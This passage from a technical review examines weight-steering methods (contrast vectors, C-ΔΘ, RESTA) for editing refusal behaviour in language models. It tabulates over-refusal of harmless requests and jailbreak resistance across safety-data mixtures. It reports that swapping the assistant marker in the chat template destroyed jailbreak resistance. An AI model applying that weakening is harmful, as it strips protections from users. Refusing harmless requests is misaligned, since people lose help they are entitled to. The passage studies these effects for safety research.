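The second copy matters because any fine-tuning run also changes the weights in ways unrelated to the trait. Suppose that each run's update is the sum of a shared part c, such as adapting to the questions and the format, and a part b specific to the behaviour:

W₊ − W = c + b₊

W₋ − W = c + b₋

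The difference between the two copies is b₊ − b₋, because the shared part c cancels. RESTA uses only one fine-tuned copy, so its vector is −c − b₋, which still contains c.

Suppose c is (3, 0), b₊ is (0, 1) and b₋ is (0, −1). The contrast between the two copies is (0, 2), which points exactly along the behaviour. The RESTA-style vector is (−3, 1), whose cosine with the behaviour is only 0.32. In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because updates don't add perfectly and the two sets of answers may differ in more than the trait. Refusals, for example, are often shorter than compliant answers.

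Fierro and Roger compared their method, weight steering, with activation steering on the same data. Activation steering was weak at changing sycophancy on questions unlike the training data. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. When they steered models towards unethical choices, activation steering produced more mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its final answer than weight steering did.

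Fierro and Roger tested refusal in a model trained to answer school mathematics problems without refusing. The refusal data covered only blatantly harmful questions, while the test used harmful questions phrased like mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusal on these questions, but activation steering did not. Mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training also generalised surprisingly far, so a vector may not be necessary when the developer controls the training. They tested only one kind of activation steering and checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions.

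### Restricting the edit to a circuit

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) combine this contrast with a limit on which weights may change. They look for a *circuit*, a small set of components that strongly affects whether the model refuses. To find it, they give the model the same harmful request twice, followed once by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant response. They then estimate how much swapping each component's output between the two runs would change the next-token probabilities.

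The components that C-ΔΘ scores are output channels of the MLP blocks. It keeps the highest-scoring 15 to 20%, which contain less than 5% of the model's weights. It trains one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, changing only the selected weights, and adds the scaled difference between the copies to the original model. Both copies are trained on the same harmful requests, so the effects of topic should largely cancel in the difference. But the training targets are template phrases, so the vector may mainly encode how a reply begins.

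The study compares over-refusal across methods tuned to refuse a similar share of harmful requests. Without this matching, a method could look safer only because it refuses more of everything. The table shows the results for requests about crime.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless refused | Harmful refused | Gemma 3 4B, harmless refused | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1.2% | 42.2% | 0.4% | 34.8% |
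| Activation steering | 25.0% | 84.6% | 68.0% | 90.2% |
| Activation steering only when a harm detector fires | 1.8% | 81.8% | 19.4% | 78.4% |
| Weight steering in the same matrices, no circuit | 15.4% | 86.0% | 3.0% | 83.0% |
| C-ΔΘ | 2.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% | 90.8% |

Kasliwal and colleagues credit the circuit for the low over-refusal. The Llama result on crime supports this, but it is an outlier. Across the other nine combinations of these two models and five kinds of harm, C-ΔΘ refused harmless requests an average of 0.1 percentage points more often than weight steering without the circuit, and harmful requests 2 points more often. The two methods also used different training settings, which may explain part of the large gap in Llama.

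As a stricter control, the study repeats C-ΔΘ on the lowest-scoring channels, with the same data, training settings and strength. In Llama, editing the real circuit raised refusals of harmful requests about 20 percentage points more than this control did, averaged over the five kinds of harm. In Gemma, the advantage was less than 4 points. Editing the lowest-scoring channels still raised Gemma's refusals of crime requests from 34.8% to 79.8%, so the choice of channels matters much less in that model.

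Unrestricted weight steering also worked well in Gemma at moderate strength. For sexual content, the steered model refused 83.0% of harmful requests and 3.6% of harmless ones, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% under C-ΔΘ. The paper's direct comparison uses a higher strength, at which the model with unrestricted steering refused 32.2% of harmless requests.

The contrast between two copies seems to matter more than the circuit. When the team trained a single copy to refuse and used it directly, it refused 93 to 100% of harmful requests across six models and five kinds of harm. But it also refused 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless requests, which a test with only harmful requests would have missed.

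The edits are not very specific to one kind of harm either. On average, the circuits for two kinds of harm shared 57% of their combined channels, while random selections of the same size would share about 11%. Training on crime requests also made Llama refuse more requests about hate, sex and legal advice.

### Two runs that differ only in their safety data

The cleanest comparison is between two chat models trained identically, except that only one receives safety examples. Ordinary base and chat pairs do not offer this comparison. It measures what safety training adds to a model, whereas RESTA measures what later damage removes. Repeating each run with another random seed would show how much of the difference is noise.

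In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models that come close to this design. They mainly wanted to know whether values are more robust when they are introduced during pretraining. To check whether the answer depended on post-training, they fine-tuned their models on five mixtures of 300,000 conversations, in which the share of safety conversations ranged from 0% to 60%.

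| Safety share | General conversations | Safety conversations | Reply tokens used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300,000 | 0 | 79.2 million |
| 5% | 285,000 | 15,000 | 77.7 million |
| 10% | 270,000 | 30,000 | 76.2 million |
| 30% | 210,000 | 90,000 | 70.0 million |
| 60% | 120,000 | 180,000 | 60.8 million |

For each mixture, the team measured resistance to jailbreaks, choices in moral dilemmas, and agreement with a written set of values. Jailbreaks succeeded much less often once the data included some safety examples, but raising their share beyond 5% helped little. The other two measures hardly changed. The weight difference between models trained on two of these mixtures would therefore probably contain resistance to harmful requests, but little of what the team means by values.

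The team did not subtract the models from each other. It released its code, data and trained models, though it is unclear whether these include the final weights for every mixture. Others could use the data and code to retrain any that are missing.

The mixtures with 0% and 60% safety data are a poor pair to compare, because the 60% model trained on less than half as many general conversations and 23% fewer reply tokens. The difference between their weights would include the effect of weaker instruction training as well as safety training. The 0% and 5% mixtures are much better matched, differing by only 2% in tokens, and most of the drop in successful jailbreaks still occurs between them. A stricter design would give both models the same general conversations, then fill the rest of one training set with safety examples and the rest of the other with harmless examples of similar length.

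The 0% mixture still includes some safety training, because a model following the written values generated its replies, which express those values on ordinary topics. The difference between the mixtures would therefore show the effect of adding explicit safety examples to a model that already has some of this training.

### Tests for a claimed safety vector

A vector that makes a model refuse more harmful requests might represent safety, or it might damage the model or make it refuse more requests of all kinds. Five tests would help distinguish these possibilities.

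The edited and unedited models should use the same chat template, and the result should also hold with a second template. Kasliwal and colleagues used each model's default template and did not vary it. Minder and colleagues varied the template, though they were not testing a vector. They found that replacing the special marker for the assistant with the plain word "assistant" destroyed the models' resistance to jailbreaks but barely changed their values.

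The test should also include a control vector of equal size. A random vector is the simplest choice, but one from the same kind of fine-tuning on harmless data would be more informative because it has the structure of a real update. For a method that filters or projects a vector, the control should be the original vector, scaled down evenly, as for Safe LoRA. C-ΔΘ comes closest to including an equal-size control with its low-scoring channels, but it matches the training and the strength, not the size of the resulting change. The main experiments on RESTA, LSSF and TRACE include no such control.

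Another useful control is a donor without safety training. Researchers could build the vector in the same way from a chat model trained only on ordinary conversation, or from a public model whose publisher documents that its training included little or no safety data. If that vector also made the recipient safer, the improvement would come from behaving like an assistant. The experiments on RESTA, LSSF, C-ΔΘ and TRACE do not include this control.

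Over-refusal needs to be measured separately, by comparing models that refuse harmful requests at similar rates. Of the methods in this section, only C-ΔΘ has a detailed test of this kind, and it uses ordinary harmless instructions. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, would be a harder test.

Finally, the edited model should keep its other skills. RESTA was tested only on the tasks that the models had been fine-tuned on. TRACE's tests added MMLU, and the tests of LSSF and C-ΔΘ also covered mathematics and instruction following. The choice of test matters because a model can get worse at following instructions while its MMLU score barely changes. C-ΔΘ lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by up to 8.5 points, while its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original. When Zhou and colleagues trained all the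 weights of the same model to resist jailbreaks, its IFEval score fell by 47 points and its MMLU score did not change.
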